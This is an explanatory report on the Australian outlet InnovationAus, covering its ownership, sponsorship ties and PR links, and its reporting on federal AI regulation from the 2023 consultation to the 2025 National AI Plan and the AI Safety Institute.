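# InnovationAus and its reporting on Australian AI regulation

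## What InnovationAus is, who runs it and who pays for it

InnovationAus.com is an Australian news site about technology and innovation policy. Corrie McLeod, a communications consultant, founded it around the end of 2015 and is its publisher. James Riley, a former newspaper reporter, is its editorial director. It is a small operation aimed mainly at people in government, research and the technology industry. Since 2023 it has covered the federal government's long argument over how to regulate artificial intelligence: a consultation in 2023, ten proposed legal duties in 2024, the decision to drop them in 2025, and the announcement of an AI safety regulator in November 2026. In this report, "InnovationAus" means the site and its podcasts, events and awards.

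### Readers and purpose

In its entry on Influencing, a site for the media and public relations trades, InnovationAus calls itself "an independent publication that reports on government policy" where that policy affects technology-based innovation, in industries from mining to medical technology. Its stated goal, which is as much a campaigner's as a reporter's, is to "galvanise new thinking and encourage new action" as the Australian economy changes. In a press release, InnovationAus (2023) described itself in similar words, but also called itself "a leading commentator" and hoped that better-informed readers would deal more successfully with government.

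McLeod described the readership in more detail in the Bionics Institute's *The importance of storytelling for successful innovation with Corrie McLeod*, an undated podcast interview that seems to be from early 2023. The newsletter went out daily to between 20,000 and 22,000 people. The largest group of readers was in the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department), which has led most of the government's work on AI. Other federal departments came next.

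Those readers matter because of how federal policy is made. A minister is responsible for a policy area, and the minister's department drafts the policy, often after publishing a discussion paper and inviting written submissions. If a plan needs new law, the minister takes a bill to parliament, where committees of MPs and senators can hold inquiries, call witnesses and make recommendations that the government can ignore. So some of the officials running an AI consultation are probably reading InnovationAus's coverage of it.

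McLeod said Riley writes with a different reader in mind, someone at a mid-sized Australian company with its own intellectual property, a real payroll and an interest in exporting, and asks what that person needs to know to flourish. She told the Bionics Institute, "The reason for the publishing is industry development." She also believed that governments had relied too heavily on grants and should use their purchasing to support local firms, a cause she said the outlet was "pretty passionate about from a reporting perspective".

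Some of the outlet's AI coverage is close to that view. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that the government should build AI capability at home instead of relying on American companies to train their models in Australia. They wanted it to buy from local firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. A newsroom could run this story on news value alone, but it is also the kind of story that a publication with McLeod's opinions on procurement would look for. McLeod is open that the outlet isn't neutral about Australian industry, so "independent" seems to mean only that no large media group owns it.

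### The people

Riley has worked in both journalism and lobbying. According to his biography on InnovationAus, he began at a weekly trade newspaper called *Computing Australia*, then wrote for several titles in Australia and Hong Kong, including the *South China Morning Post* and *The Sydney Morning Herald*. He spent seven years at *The Australian*, the national daily, including a period in the press gallery, the group of reporters who work from Parliament House in Canberra. He then became a government relations consultant. He was also director of government relations and protocol for the Australian subsidiary of Deutsche Messe, a German trade fair group, and corporate and government clients hired him to help shape their public messages. This background gives an editor good contacts and a sense of how government officials think, but it also means he has been paid to shape the kind of messages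 his reporters have to see through.

McLeod has a background in communications, with degrees in media studies and marketing. She told the Bionics Institute that she had started her consultancy, Espresso Communications, some twenty years earlier while on maternity leave, as something to do until she went back to work. InnovationAus came much later, and she dated its start to within about six weeks of the National Innovation and Science Agenda, the package for start-ups and research that Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, announced in December 2015. She thought publishing was at a low point because business models built on "volume of eyeballs" left little room for substantive coverage. She bet that quality would build value, though she said that how to make money from it "was not well known" and that the company was still learning.

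The newsroom had four reporters when she spoke. Riley and one other worked in the press gallery and two worked in Sydney, while a larger group produced events and design. By October 2026 the editor was Justin Hendry, according to that month's InnovationAus podcast notes. An older iTnews profile, *Justin Hendry*, describes him as deputy editor of that technology news site, where he covered government IT from 2017, and before that as a journalist at Intermedium, a public sector research firm.

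Joseph Brookes, a reporter, has written for the site on privacy and on automated decisions by government. His *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) covers the return of some of the country's most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. Officials had begun suspending the penalties more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to carry out social security policy properly. The employment department told him that the necessary IT changes and better staff training were "being put in place". Advocates answered that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The story raises the question of who is responsible for a machine's decision about a person, which recurs in the regulation debate, though the system involved is not frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The story is also unflattering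 to a federal department, which is some evidence of independence because many of the outlet's readers are federal officials.

### What it publishes

Staff news reports are the core of what InnovationAus publishes, but it also runs a good deal of material by people outside its staff. A reader who wants to know what "InnovationAus said" about AI has to distinguish between the two.

Riley's signed columns are opinion pieces, and they are sometimes warm towards their subjects. An undated column, *Ed Husic and the Future of Work*, called Ed Husic, then the opposition Labor Party's spokesman on the digital economy, "a pragmatic original thinker" who understood the industry. Husic was later the minister in charge of the industry department, from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025 according to the archive note on his *Pearcey Oration*, and proposed the ten duties known as the mandatory guardrails. Riley's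 good opinion of Husic predates that proposal, which is relevant to the outlet's coverage of what became of it.

Guest writers supply much of the rest of the opinion. InnovationAus publishes essays by people in industry and universities under the heading *The Innovation Papers*. One contributor, Adam Gilmour, writes about sovereignty from the perspective of someone in the space and defence business. Academics also write ordinary opinion pieces for the site. *The geopolitical weight of our strategic industrial priorities* (Zhang, Green and Dodgson, 2024), about the government's industry policy, appeared there in September 2024 and then on the University of Technology Sydney's website.

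Some of the politicians InnovationAus reports on also write for it. The author list beside Hendry's October 2026 article included several people directly involved in AI policy. Among them were Husic and Andrew Charlton, the Labor politician who helped set up the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The list also included two senators who have contested the government's approach, the independent David Pocock and David Shoebridge of the Greens, as well as Liberal politicians such as Aaron Violi and Dave Sharma. The list gives no dates, and some of them may have written their articles before they held office.

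The same list includes dozens of reporters from the Reuters news agency, such as David Shepardson and Foo Yun Chee, and The Conversation, a site that publishes academics. Much of the international technology news on InnovationAus is therefore agency copy, with angles chosen by Reuters. InnovationAus has also bought, or at least traded for, help with covering federal politics. Under the 2023 partnership it announced with Canberra IQ, a political digest, its homepage carried a daily set of links to policy documents and parliamentary business. *InnovationAus refreshes and launches Asia arm* (Richardson, 2019) reported an earlier expansion, a desk called InnovationAsia, which Riley had wanted so that the outlet would cover Asia as well as Silicon Valley.

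As well as a ceremony, the awards produce company profiles, which run under the InnovationAus Awards heading. Those on InnovationAus include profiles of Hone Carbon, which measures carbon in soil, and the security firm Sapien Cyber. The profiles are friendly, and their subjects are Australian companies with a product to sell, much like the reader Riley writes for.

InnovationAus has produced podcasts since 2020. *NewsWrap* is a weekly conversation of about twenty minutes in which Riley, usually with Hendry, discusses the news. *The Commercial Disco* is an interview show, and a third series is called *Delivery*. In October 2026, guests on the InnovationAus podcast feed included Annabelle Herd, who runs the recording industry's association and wants AI companies held to copyright law, and Belinda Dennett, the chief executive of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, who is also on the site's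 author list. The podcasts are useful for learning what the editors think, because Riley and Hendry speak more freely there than a news story allows.

### Ownership and sponsors

InnovationAus belongs to the Hello Espresso group, whose chief executive is McLeod. She told the Bionics Institute that Espresso Communications came first, and that Hello Espresso became its parent company when she added InnovationAus. Espresso Communications is a public relations agency. Companies pay it to get their message across, to journalists among others, and McLeod said "we do a lot of media training". She therefore heads both a newsroom that covers technology companies and an agency that they hire.

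In July 2024 the group moved further in that direction. Innovation Advisory's *Strategic advisory launches for deep tech commercialisation* (2024) announced a new firm, founded by the leaders of Espresso Communications and InnovationAus, that sells communications and marketing strategy to technology companies, including those in artificial intelligence. Its services include "industry and government stakeholder mapping", which means identifying the officials and industry figures a client should know. The contact address was at innovationaus.com. If an AI company becomes a client, McLeod's group will earn fees from a business with a direct interest in how strict the government's AI rules are, while her reporters cover those rules.

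Mimecast, an email security company, is an example of how the agency's work and InnovationAus' can overlap. An undated article in the advertising trade magazine B&T, *Espresso Communications Announces Six New Clients & Three New Hires*, listed Mimecast among the agency's new clients. In December 2022 Mimecast sponsored an InnovationAus lunch on the cyber security of small businesses. McLeod attended, along with two Mimecast staff, a representative of the government's cyber security centre and one from the Small Business Ombudsman's office. The white paper that followed, InnovationAus' *Insights into the cybersecurity challenges of Australia’s lifeblood, SMBs* (2022), called for a coordinated effort by governments, industry bodies and security vendors, of which Mimecast is one. Its last page carries Mimecast's company description and the contact details of its marketing director. In October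 2026, Mimecast was still one of the content categories on the InnovationAus site.

The *B&T* article is undated, so it doesn't show whether Mimecast was still paying the agency when it paid for the lunch. Microsoft, IBM and Oracle have categories on the site, but that doesn't prove they paid, since China and Tax have categories too. None of this shows whether a news reporter ever went easy on Mimecast.

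InnovationAus partly addresses the worry by labelling commercial material. It has a separate category for "Partner Content", which is material published under a commercial arrangement with the organisation it features. The white paper has "Sponsored by" on its cover. Its podcast notes list Granicus and Verizon as partners in particular series, and McLeod, the publisher, hosted those episodes herself, without Riley. Riley's biography mentions the Hello Espresso Group in its first sentence.

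The separation has been looser at times. In an early staff notice, InnovationAus welcomed Elaine McFadden as "Editor and Partnerships Manager", a job that combined newsroom and commercial roles. It also once ran a series made with Verizon in the same stream as its ordinary news, although the summary named the partner. Labels show readers who paid for an item, but not whether a company quoted in a normal news story is also a client of Espresso or Innovation Advisory, which would be more useful to know in coverage of AI policy. InnovationAus applies this sort of test to others. In its podcast notes in November 2026, it remarked on a new AI lobby group "with opaque funding sources" that had flown journalists to the United States.

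One sponsor, CSIRO, is the federal government's science agency. It paid for a run of *Commercial Disco* episodes, and InnovationAus disclosed this in the notes for each one. One episode was an interview with Johanna Weaver, who directed a technology policy centre at the Australian National University, about Australia's influence on how the world governs technology. Because InnovationAus covers federal science and technology policy, CSIRO's money deserves the same scrutiny as a software company's.

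McLeod told the Bionics Institute that sponsors like to pay to reach one kind of person in one kind of industry, while her readers are spread across government, universities, professional services and growing companies. This makes the audience valuable but hard to sell to sponsors, which helps explain why InnovationAus relies on events, awards and partnerships.

### The log-in and the promised paywall

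For its first years anyone could read the site freely. Riley then told readers in a notice on the site that they would soon have to log in and give their name, organisation, position and email address. The notice is undated, but it mentions eight years of publishing and was online by early May 2024, so it dates from 2023 or early 2024.

Riley wrote that the change would help InnovationAus maintain the frequency and quality of its reporting and expand into areas such as defence and climate technology. He also wanted to respond to AI tools that "spend their days scraping the un-gated internet", which he said were repackaging valuable reporting and reselling it as their own product. He considered a gate at the entrance a sensible response. A paywall for premium articles would come "over time", but he was in no hurry and set no date.

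A log-in is a modest defence against scraping. It probably has a commercial use too, though Riley didn't dwell on it. A publisher that knows each reader's employer and job title can show sponsors whom they are reaching, which helps with the problem McLeod had described. The notice also gives InnovationAus a stake in one of the issues it covers. The outlet had told its readers that AI tools were taking its work, and whether AI companies may take published work without paying for it is among the most bitterly contested questions in Australian AI policy.

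## 2023 and 2024: from a discussion paper to ten proposed guardrails

### The 2023 consultation

InnovationAus was covering the copyright dispute before the government asked the public how to regulate AI. In a submission to a separate review of copyright enforcement, Google asked for exceptions that would let technology companies mine websites for material to build AI tools. InnovationAus reported that two industry groups, one of which represented Google, supported the idea.

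The broader consultation began with a discussion paper and ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. In the paper, *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked whether Australia's existing rules were good enough. It invited ideas for voluntary measures, such as tools and principles, and enforceable ones, such as laws and mandatory standards. The department received 510 submissions, according to Information Age's *Australia's plan to embrace safe AI*.

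One of them came from the Tech Council of Australia, the technology sector's peak lobby group. It accepted that AI needed new "guardrails and regulations" but opposed a single AI Act like the European Union's. InnovationAus set out the council's reasoning at length in *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. The council argued that AI covers many technologies and uses, and that Australia already has laws that apply to a product however it works, along with rules for particular industries. It said another layer would add confusion, and that companies would take their investment offshore if the government also tightened copyright. The council would accept closer attention to riskier uses, such as facial recognition. It also opposed a single AI regulator, preferring a body of experts to help existing regulators apply the laws they had.

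The submission is the story's only source, and the story includes no response to the council. The council's warning of an exodus is a prediction, and InnovationAus quoted no company that had left or threatened to leave. But the story does report that Google and Microsoft are council members and that Google had asked for copyright exceptions, so readers can see who would gain if ministers took the warning seriously.

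The disagreement became easier to see once the department began publishing submissions. In *Trust and adoption will fulfill AI's productivity promise*, Brookes found "overwhelming support" for more guardrails but a split between industry and everyone else over what they should be. Husic was still choosing between a risk-based approach, with rules that get stricter as the possible harm grows, and one based on general principles. Another InnovationAus story described AI regulation as a coming "battleground" for Anthony Albanese's Labor government.

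### The interim response and the expert group

Husic chose the risk-based approach. In January 2024 he released an interim response to the consultation. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said it would focus on high-risk settings, where harm could be hard to reverse, and leave most other AI largely alone. The government was "now considering" mandatory guardrails.

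Brookes reported the story before the official release and in firmer terms. He wrote in *Law reform for high-risk AI on the way* that Australia "will have mandatory safeguards" for high-risk uses such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare, while uses like spam filters would face little or no intervention. He expected the rules to require independent testing before release, disclosure to users and named individuals responsible for safety. Information Age also wrote that Australia "will introduce" safeguards, but iTnews used the government's more cautious wording in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. The difference mattered because the government dropped the guardrails in 2025.

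Brookes also wrote that the commitment followed "crackdowns in the EU and Canada", though neither was in force at the time. The European Parliament didn't approve the EU's AI Act until March 2024, and Canada's bill was still before its parliament that September.

Brookes was more sceptical in his next story, *'Light on and late'*. He wrote that the response had set a "philosophical" direction but committed the government to little, and that experts wanted it to move faster and to invest. Husic had declared self-regulation over for risky technologies but wouldn't give a date for the new rules. UNSW BusinessThink's *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?* similarly called the response "a little light and a little late".

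Husic appointed a temporary group of twelve experts in law, ethics and technology to work out what the guardrails should be. The group first met on 2 February 2024 and was due to finish on 30 June, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New expert group will help guide future safe and responsible AI* (2024). In the longer term, the government intended to "establish a permanent expert advisory body" for regulators and policymakers, according to the group's terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024).

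Ministers did not all describe AI regulation in the same way. In early 2024, Brookes reported in InnovationAus that Stephen Jones, the assistant treasurer, wanted it to focus on activities and harms rather than the technology itself. His position was close to the Tech Council's earlier argument, but Husic's experts were then designing duties specifically for AI.

### Opinion on the site

The interim response also produced opinion, most of it from outside the newsroom. Riley's news report *Too much focus on AI downside, not enough investment* covered the views of Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at the University of Adelaide, who argued that Australia worried too much about regulating AI's risks and did too little to secure its benefits. He thought the country had lost a decade by underinvesting in machine learning, and that it would take a billion dollars just to secure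 a supply of skilled people. He said the government had put its efforts into "ring-fencing through legislation" some of the riskier uses of foreign AI, though at that point it had only said it was considering such legislation.

Riley chose to report this view, which suits an outlet that exists to promote Australian industry, but it shouldn't be read as his own position on the guardrails. Van den Hengel's case for investment doesn't require weaker rules, because a government could fund local AI research and regulate dangerous uses at the same time.

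Sherman Young, a deputy vice-chancellor at RMIT University in Melbourne, made a different complaint in a guest essay for InnovationAus, *Red flags or not, AI regulation must look to the future*. He argued that the officials who once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of a motor car had regulated the individual vehicle and its immediate dangers, but missed how cars would remake cities and economies. He feared that governments would do the same with AI. He thought the interim response treated AI as something people could choose to use in some places and avoid in others, when software companies were already building it into everything from office programs to phones.

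Young also questioned whether AI was always the right thing to regulate. He argued that people discriminate without AI, so the main problem with an AI system that scores citizens on their behaviour is the scoring itself. He wanted human and machine drivers to face the same tests of ability and judgement. In schools, he thought guidelines for responsible AI use had the wrong emphasis, because preparing students for a world full of AI was the bigger job.

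His comparison shows what early regulators overlooked better than it shows what they should have done. He conceded that "we probably do need the metaphorical man with the red flag" for now, and he proposed no alternative rule. The industry department later supported regulating AI separately by arguing that Australia has specific rules for developing gene and nuclear technologies but few for AI, and that developers can often prevent a harm before anyone uses the product. A rule that applies only to the driver, whether human or machine, takes effect too late for that.

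The outlet's own writers seem to have said less. The InnovationAus listings include no staff column on AI regulation from the weeks around the interim response or from the end of 2024. Riley was writing about other subjects, including the slow start of the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment fund. For these two years, the newsroom's attitude to the guardrails shows mainly in the stories it chose and the people it quoted.

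### What the government proposed

On 5 September 2024 Husic released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which is much blunter than the interim response. The department had concluded that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. It proposed ten guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, numbered below in the official order.

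| Purpose | What an organisation would have to do |
|---|---|
| Accountability and risk management | Publish a process for governing its AI and complying with regulators (1); identify risks and reduce them (2) |
| Data and testing | Protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data (3); test the model and monitor the system in use (4) |
| Human oversight | Make sure a person can control the system or intervene (5) |
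| Transparency and challenge | Tell users about AI decisions, interactions and content (6); let affected people challenge its use or results (7); share information with other organisations in the supply chain (8) |
| Records and conformity assessment | Keep records that let outsiders check compliance (9); carry out assessments that demonstrate and certify it (10) |

Suppose a hospital bought an AI system to help decide which patients to see first. The developer would have to test the system and tell the hospital enough about the data and the model for it to manage the risks. The hospital would have to monitor the system's performance, tell patients about the system, and let staff overrule it and patients contest the result. These duties would apply before a patient was harmed, whereas a negligence claim comes afterwards.

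All of this depended on what counted as high-risk AI. For systems with known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed judging risk by principles, including the possible effect on people's rights and on their physical and mental health. Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but with a fixed list a company could be more certain whether its product is covered.

The department proposed a separate definition for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The law firm Sparke Helmore said that people can apply these models in contexts their designers never planned for, so some of the risks are impossible to foresee. This part of the proposal would have applied directly to frontier AI.

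Malcolm Crompton, a former privacy commissioner, objected that people talk about risk management but "nobody asks the prior question: risk allocation". Brookes quoted him in an undated report, *'Risk allocation' left out of Australia's AI debate*. Crompton meant that the debate accepted social harm in return for large economic gains without asking who would bear it. His objection would apply to almost any scheme of this kind. A right to challenge a decision helps the person harmed, but only after someone else has decided to take the risk.

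The department offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law:

- Amend existing laws one at a time, so that each area of regulation has its own version of the guardrails.
- Pass a framework law that defines the guardrails once, and amend existing laws to work with it.
- Pass a single AI Act for the whole economy, which Sparke Helmore noted would come with an independent regulator.

The first option is closest to what the Tech Council wanted in 2023, and the third is what it had opposed. An organisation could therefore welcome the guardrails and still fight hard over the law that would contain them.

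Husic released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day, and it took effect immediately. *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* (Newcomb, Horder and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard had "very similar guardrails" but that businesses could apply them to AI at any level of risk. The department hoped companies would use the standard to start building the habits a later law would require, though it had just argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough.

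### How InnovationAus reported it

InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* is a good example of the outlet's policy reporting. The original version must have been published before the announcement, because the article describes Husic as about to release the paper, and a note at the end says that his comments and the industry's reaction were added at 11 am. As in January, the newsroom seems to have known about the announcement in advance.

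The article lists all ten guardrails in close to official language, which is useful to a public servant or a compliance manager, though other readers might have wanted an explanation of "conformity assessment". It also names the three legal options but doesn't explain how they differ or who would enforce the rules under each. Its largest omission is the separate category for general-purpose AI models like ChatGPT. InnovationAus described only the test based on rights and health, although it mentioned ChatGPT's arrival to show how long the government had taken.

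InnovationAus was better on timing. Husic wouldn't give a timetable, so it worked one out from the parliamentary calendar. The government still had to hold a four-week consultation, few sitting days remained in the year, and an election was due by May 2025. Even a bill introduced straight after the consultation would probably not pass until early 2025, just before the election. This showed readers how easily the plan might slip, which the minister's statements didn't make clear.

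The article quotes Husic, Treasurer Jim Chalmers, senior industry department official Helen Wilson, and Simon Bush, who ran the Australian Information Industry Association. Six of the ten quotations are Husic's. Bush, the only person quoted from outside government, wanted the guardrails enacted "as quickly as possible" because they would give industry certainty and encourage companies to adopt AI. InnovationAus reported that his association and the Tech Council, which also welcomed the proposals, had been observers of the expert group. It didn't mention that the Tech Council had argued against an AI Act a year earlier.

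InnovationAus named three of the twelve experts, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh, but quoted none of them. The article includes no one speaking for consumers, workers or artists, no opposition politician and no critic of the plan. The 11 am deadline partly explains this, but other comment was available that day. In a statement titled *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, said the community needed "more effective legal protections". The institute also supported the proposals, but because of the risk of harm to people rather than Bush's reason, certainty for business.

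The Nightly, a general news outlet, gave a more dramatic account. Jervis-Bardy's *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence* opened with a "sweeping" AI Act and gave facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use. InnovationAus led with the guardrails and introduced the Act as one of three possibilities. This order was better because the guardrails were common to all three options, while the Act might never be passed. But The Nightly's example helps an ordinary reader understand the concern more quickly than anything in the InnovationAus report.

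InnovationAus also reported that the expert group's term now ran to the end of September, but that the group was still temporary. Wilson had told a Senate committee in August that the planned permanent advisory body would have "a much broader remit" and different skills. InnovationAus kept covering the plan until the government abandoned it, and Startup Daily (2025) credited the outlet for its story on that decision.

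The consultation closed on 4 October 2024. There was broad support for regulating high-risk AI but no agreement on an AI Act, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Time-Consuming and Costly* (2024). Opponents included the country's main digital regulators, which saw no need for a specific AI law and said it would cut across the boundaries between their agencies, as Cropp and Panichi reported in *Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law* (2024). In December, when Husic had still not introduced a bill, Hendry reported in InnovationAus on a National AI Capability Plan, meant to capture more of AI's economic benefits because Australian businesses were slow to adopt it.

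## 2025: guardrails dropped, a national plan and a safety institute

### From Husic to Ayres

Labor won the federal election in May 2025, and within days Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, was out of the ministry. InnovationAus' *Tim Ayres named Industry minister in new-look Cabinet* described him as "spectacularly dumped from the frontbench". Senator Tim Ayres, whom the story called a "manufacturing advocate", replaced him. Charlton became Ayres's deputy in the new role of assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. Information Age attributed Husic's removal to "factional power plays" within Labor, so he doesn't seem to have lost the job over AI.

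In February, Riley (2025) covered an evening of three-minute speeches on technology policy at Parliament House, in a report that a blogger reposted as *Is Our Government Innovating and Leading?* Senator Pocock said that the government had "started out pretty well" with its consultations on AI but had missed its own timetable, and that parliament had "dropped the ball". Riley opened with Charlton, who thought Australia's future "meal ticket" was the global digital economy, and turned to Pocock about halfway through. Pocock was the only one of the four speakers he quoted on regulation.

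Information Age reported that Ayres used his first major speech as minister to urge Australia to "lean in" to AI. He then gave Riley a long podcast interview. According to Riley's *Ayres on Australia’s plan for economy-wide AI capability*, the minister's priorities were attracting investment in data centres, building Australian software capability, and spreading AI through the economy to raise productivity. He compared this with the government's investment in PsiQuantum, a Californian quantum computing company, which he hoped would give local firms access and advantages they wouldn't otherwise have.

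The article mentions regulation in one sentence near the end, which says the interview also covered a regulatory system that would give the public the confidence to embrace AI. It doesn't mention the guardrails, although the government hadn't yet announced that it was dropping them. Their future was an obvious question for a new minister, and many of the outlet's readers worked in his department, but it is unclear from the article whether Riley asked about it.

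### The productivity debate

The opposition was also talking about productivity. In June, InnovationAus' *Dave Sharma sounds alarm on restrictive AI regulation* reported that the Liberal senator, who had just become a shadow assistant minister, wanted a light-handed approach because businesses and workers needed to experiment with AI and redesign their processes around it. He said trying to identify every potential risk beforehand was "a recipe for stasis and inaction". He also attacked Ayres' suggestion that unions should have more say in how employers use AI.

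Sharma was describing a stricter scheme than the one Husic had proposed. The mandatory guardrails would have left most AI alone, and even for high-risk uses they fell well short of trying to anticipate everything in advance. The article doesn't mention this. Its only source is Sharma, a critic of regulation, and it includes no reply from Ayres or a union. It came from an interview on the InnovationAus *Commercial Disco podcast with James Riley* (2025), where Riley introduced Sharma as "very well known to this industry". One-source stories are common when a newsroom turns its podcasts into articles.

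The notes for InnovationAus' *News Wrap* (2025) of 4 July describe a week that was "all about artificial intelligence and the national productivity debate". Three weeks later, the topics in Riley's *News Wrap* (2025) included the United States' new AI Action Plan and the "ongoing debate over AI regulation". These notes show what Riley and Hendry thought was worth discussing, but not what either man concluded. Riley's written pieces on Pocock's speech and Ayres's priorities report other people's arguments without adding his own.

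Marina Yue Zhang, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, argued in an opinion piece for InnovationAus (2025) that deregulation alone wouldn't deliver the benefits of AI. Zhang was replying to Danielle Wood, the head of the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. Wood had called AI a general-purpose technology like electricity and wanted the government to remove obstacles to its use. Electricity changed economies only after countries had built grids and appliances and set up regulatory frameworks, and the effect took half a century to reach factories. Zhang thought AI would need similar groundwork, including public investment in computing power, data and training.

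Zhang accused Wood of offering a false choice between "getting out of the way" and "picking winners". Other countries, including middle powers such as Singapore and South Korea, were spending heavily on sovereign AI (AI capability built, owned or controlled within a country). Australia ranked 28th of 36 countries in Stanford University's AI Index but around the top ten per capita for policy and governance. Zhang considered its strength in policy and governance a real advantage, but one that would mean little without domestic capability.

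By this account, firms hesitate to invest when they can't predict the rules, so clear regulation could help adoption. Bush had made a similar argument for passing the guardrails quickly. But Zhang's piece never mentions the guardrails, and its main complaint is that Australia was spending too little.

A day later InnovationAus published the opposing case on subsidies in *Dr Stephen King* (2025), an interview with one of Wood's fellow commissioners. Its notes summarised the commission's view that paying to build Australian language models was "a terrible idea". Neither item dealt with who should be liable when an AI system harms someone.

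In August, Startup Daily reported that Greens senator Shoebridge wanted parliament to legislate for "a degree of rigour and testing" before AI spread further, particularly in government and financial services. He blamed the failure to legislate on Australia's "learned helplessness" in the face of lobbying by technology companies. He already treated Husic's work as abandoned, almost four months before the government confirmed that it was.

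In November, Riley interviewed Sunita Bose, the managing director of the industry group DIGI. The notes for InnovationAus' *DIGI managing director Sunita Bose* (2025) describe the subject as the balance between regulating big tech and "recognising the industry's own work". The interviews with Bose, Ayres, Sharma and King took place within about six months, and all four guests had reasons to emphasise growth or industry's own efforts. Four guests are a small sample, and a trade publication will naturally talk to ministers and industry, but an interview with someone like Shoebridge would have tested their arguments.

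### The AI Safety Institute

Late in November the government announced an AI safety institute. InnovationAus reported the plan before the ministers' Tuesday morning announcement, as it had with the interim response and the guardrails. Its article *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) said the institute would open early in 2026 to assess risks from emerging AI systems. It also said Australia was the only signatory of the 2024 Seoul declaration, an agreement between governments on AI safety, without such an institute. The Point, a news site, quoted the article's opening in its live blog and sent readers to InnovationAus for the rest.

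The point about Seoul had come from campaigners, a group of Australian AI experts who said in a March statement that Australia was the only signatory yet to deliver on its commitments for an institute. Journal of Cyber Policy (2025) carried the statement, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, and The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) repeated the point in April. InnovationAus mentioned the experts' call but presented the comparison as fact.

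The official record is less definite about what Australia had promised. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said in its account of the summit that Australia would join an international network of safety institutes, "with the Department coordinating activities", which could mean that the department itself would fill the role. But at the press conference where he and Ayres announced the institute, Charlton said the government had committed at Seoul to establish one. His statement gave the outlet good grounds for calling the announcement a late delivery on a promise.

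Ministers gave the institute a wide range of work. In Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said it would:

- evaluate new AI capabilities and carry out technical assessments
- advise where laws might need updating, and help regulators act together
- publish research and work with similar institutes overseas.

They also said the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but Ayres later said it would provide advice and would not operate as a regulator, according to AAP, the national news agency. If it found a model dangerous, it could tell the minister or the relevant regulator, but someone else with the legal power to do so would have to issue any order to the company.

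The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, according to its website. Ayres told AAP that Britain and Canada had set theirs up the same way, and that he trusted the department to give him "frank and fearless advice". The arrangement gives the institute quick access to ministers, but it also puts the people who test AI for danger in the department that is trying to attract AI investment.

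The institute's budget was modest. SmartCompany's *Australia's Planned AI Advisory Body Has Been Scrapped* (2025) reported that the government would provide $29.9 million in its mid-year budget update, and AAP described the institute as trailing its global peers. Still, the idea had wide support, and an institute that only advises is easier for business to accept than ten legal duties. Information Age noted that the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the country's academy of technological sciences had both called for an institute.

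### The National AI Plan

A week later, on 2 December, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its *National AI Plan* (2025), which relies on existing law instead of the mandatory guardrails. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, calls Australia's legal frameworks "robust" and says regulators will stay responsible for AI harms in their own areas. The new institute would support them with testing and advice.

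Much of this resembles what the Tech Council asked for in 2023, so InnovationAus's story on the council's submission gave readers a fair preview of the policy the government adopted more than two years later.

The government's approach has good arguments behind it. Laws on discrimination or misleading conduct apply whether or not a company used AI, and the regulators who enforce them know their industries. A government can also change one law when a particular problem appears, without first agreeing on rules for the whole economy. Two academics made further arguments in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025). Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, said it was almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought building on current law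 would help avoid gaps and overlaps.

Chahl's objection is strong against a single AI Act but weaker against rules that apply only to high-risk uses. Lawmakers can list those uses or describe the harm, so they have less need to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

The government's position is hard to reconcile with its own record. Fifteen months after calling the regulatory system "not fit for purpose", the industry department was relying on it, though the law had changed much less than the department's opinion of it.

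The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). Other critics doubted that existing laws would be adequate. Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that these laws had failed to protect the news media when digital platforms took much of its revenue, so he questioned whether they could handle a larger disruption. Farida Akhtar, who studies automated financial advice at Macquarie University, pointed to confusion about who is liable when that advice goes wrong, which people with little financial or digital knowledge are least able to resolve.

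Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications and the system marks down older people. Age discrimination is unlawful with or without AI, as the government would say. But a rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved, and so have little reason to complain. If this use counted as high-risk, the guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants about the AI and let them challenge the result.

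General-purpose models are a harder problem for the plan. A regulator for medicine or banking can deal with what happens in its own industry, but no industry regulator is responsible for a frontier AI model that thousands of businesses use for different things. The institute could test such a model, but under the plan it could do little more than report what it found.

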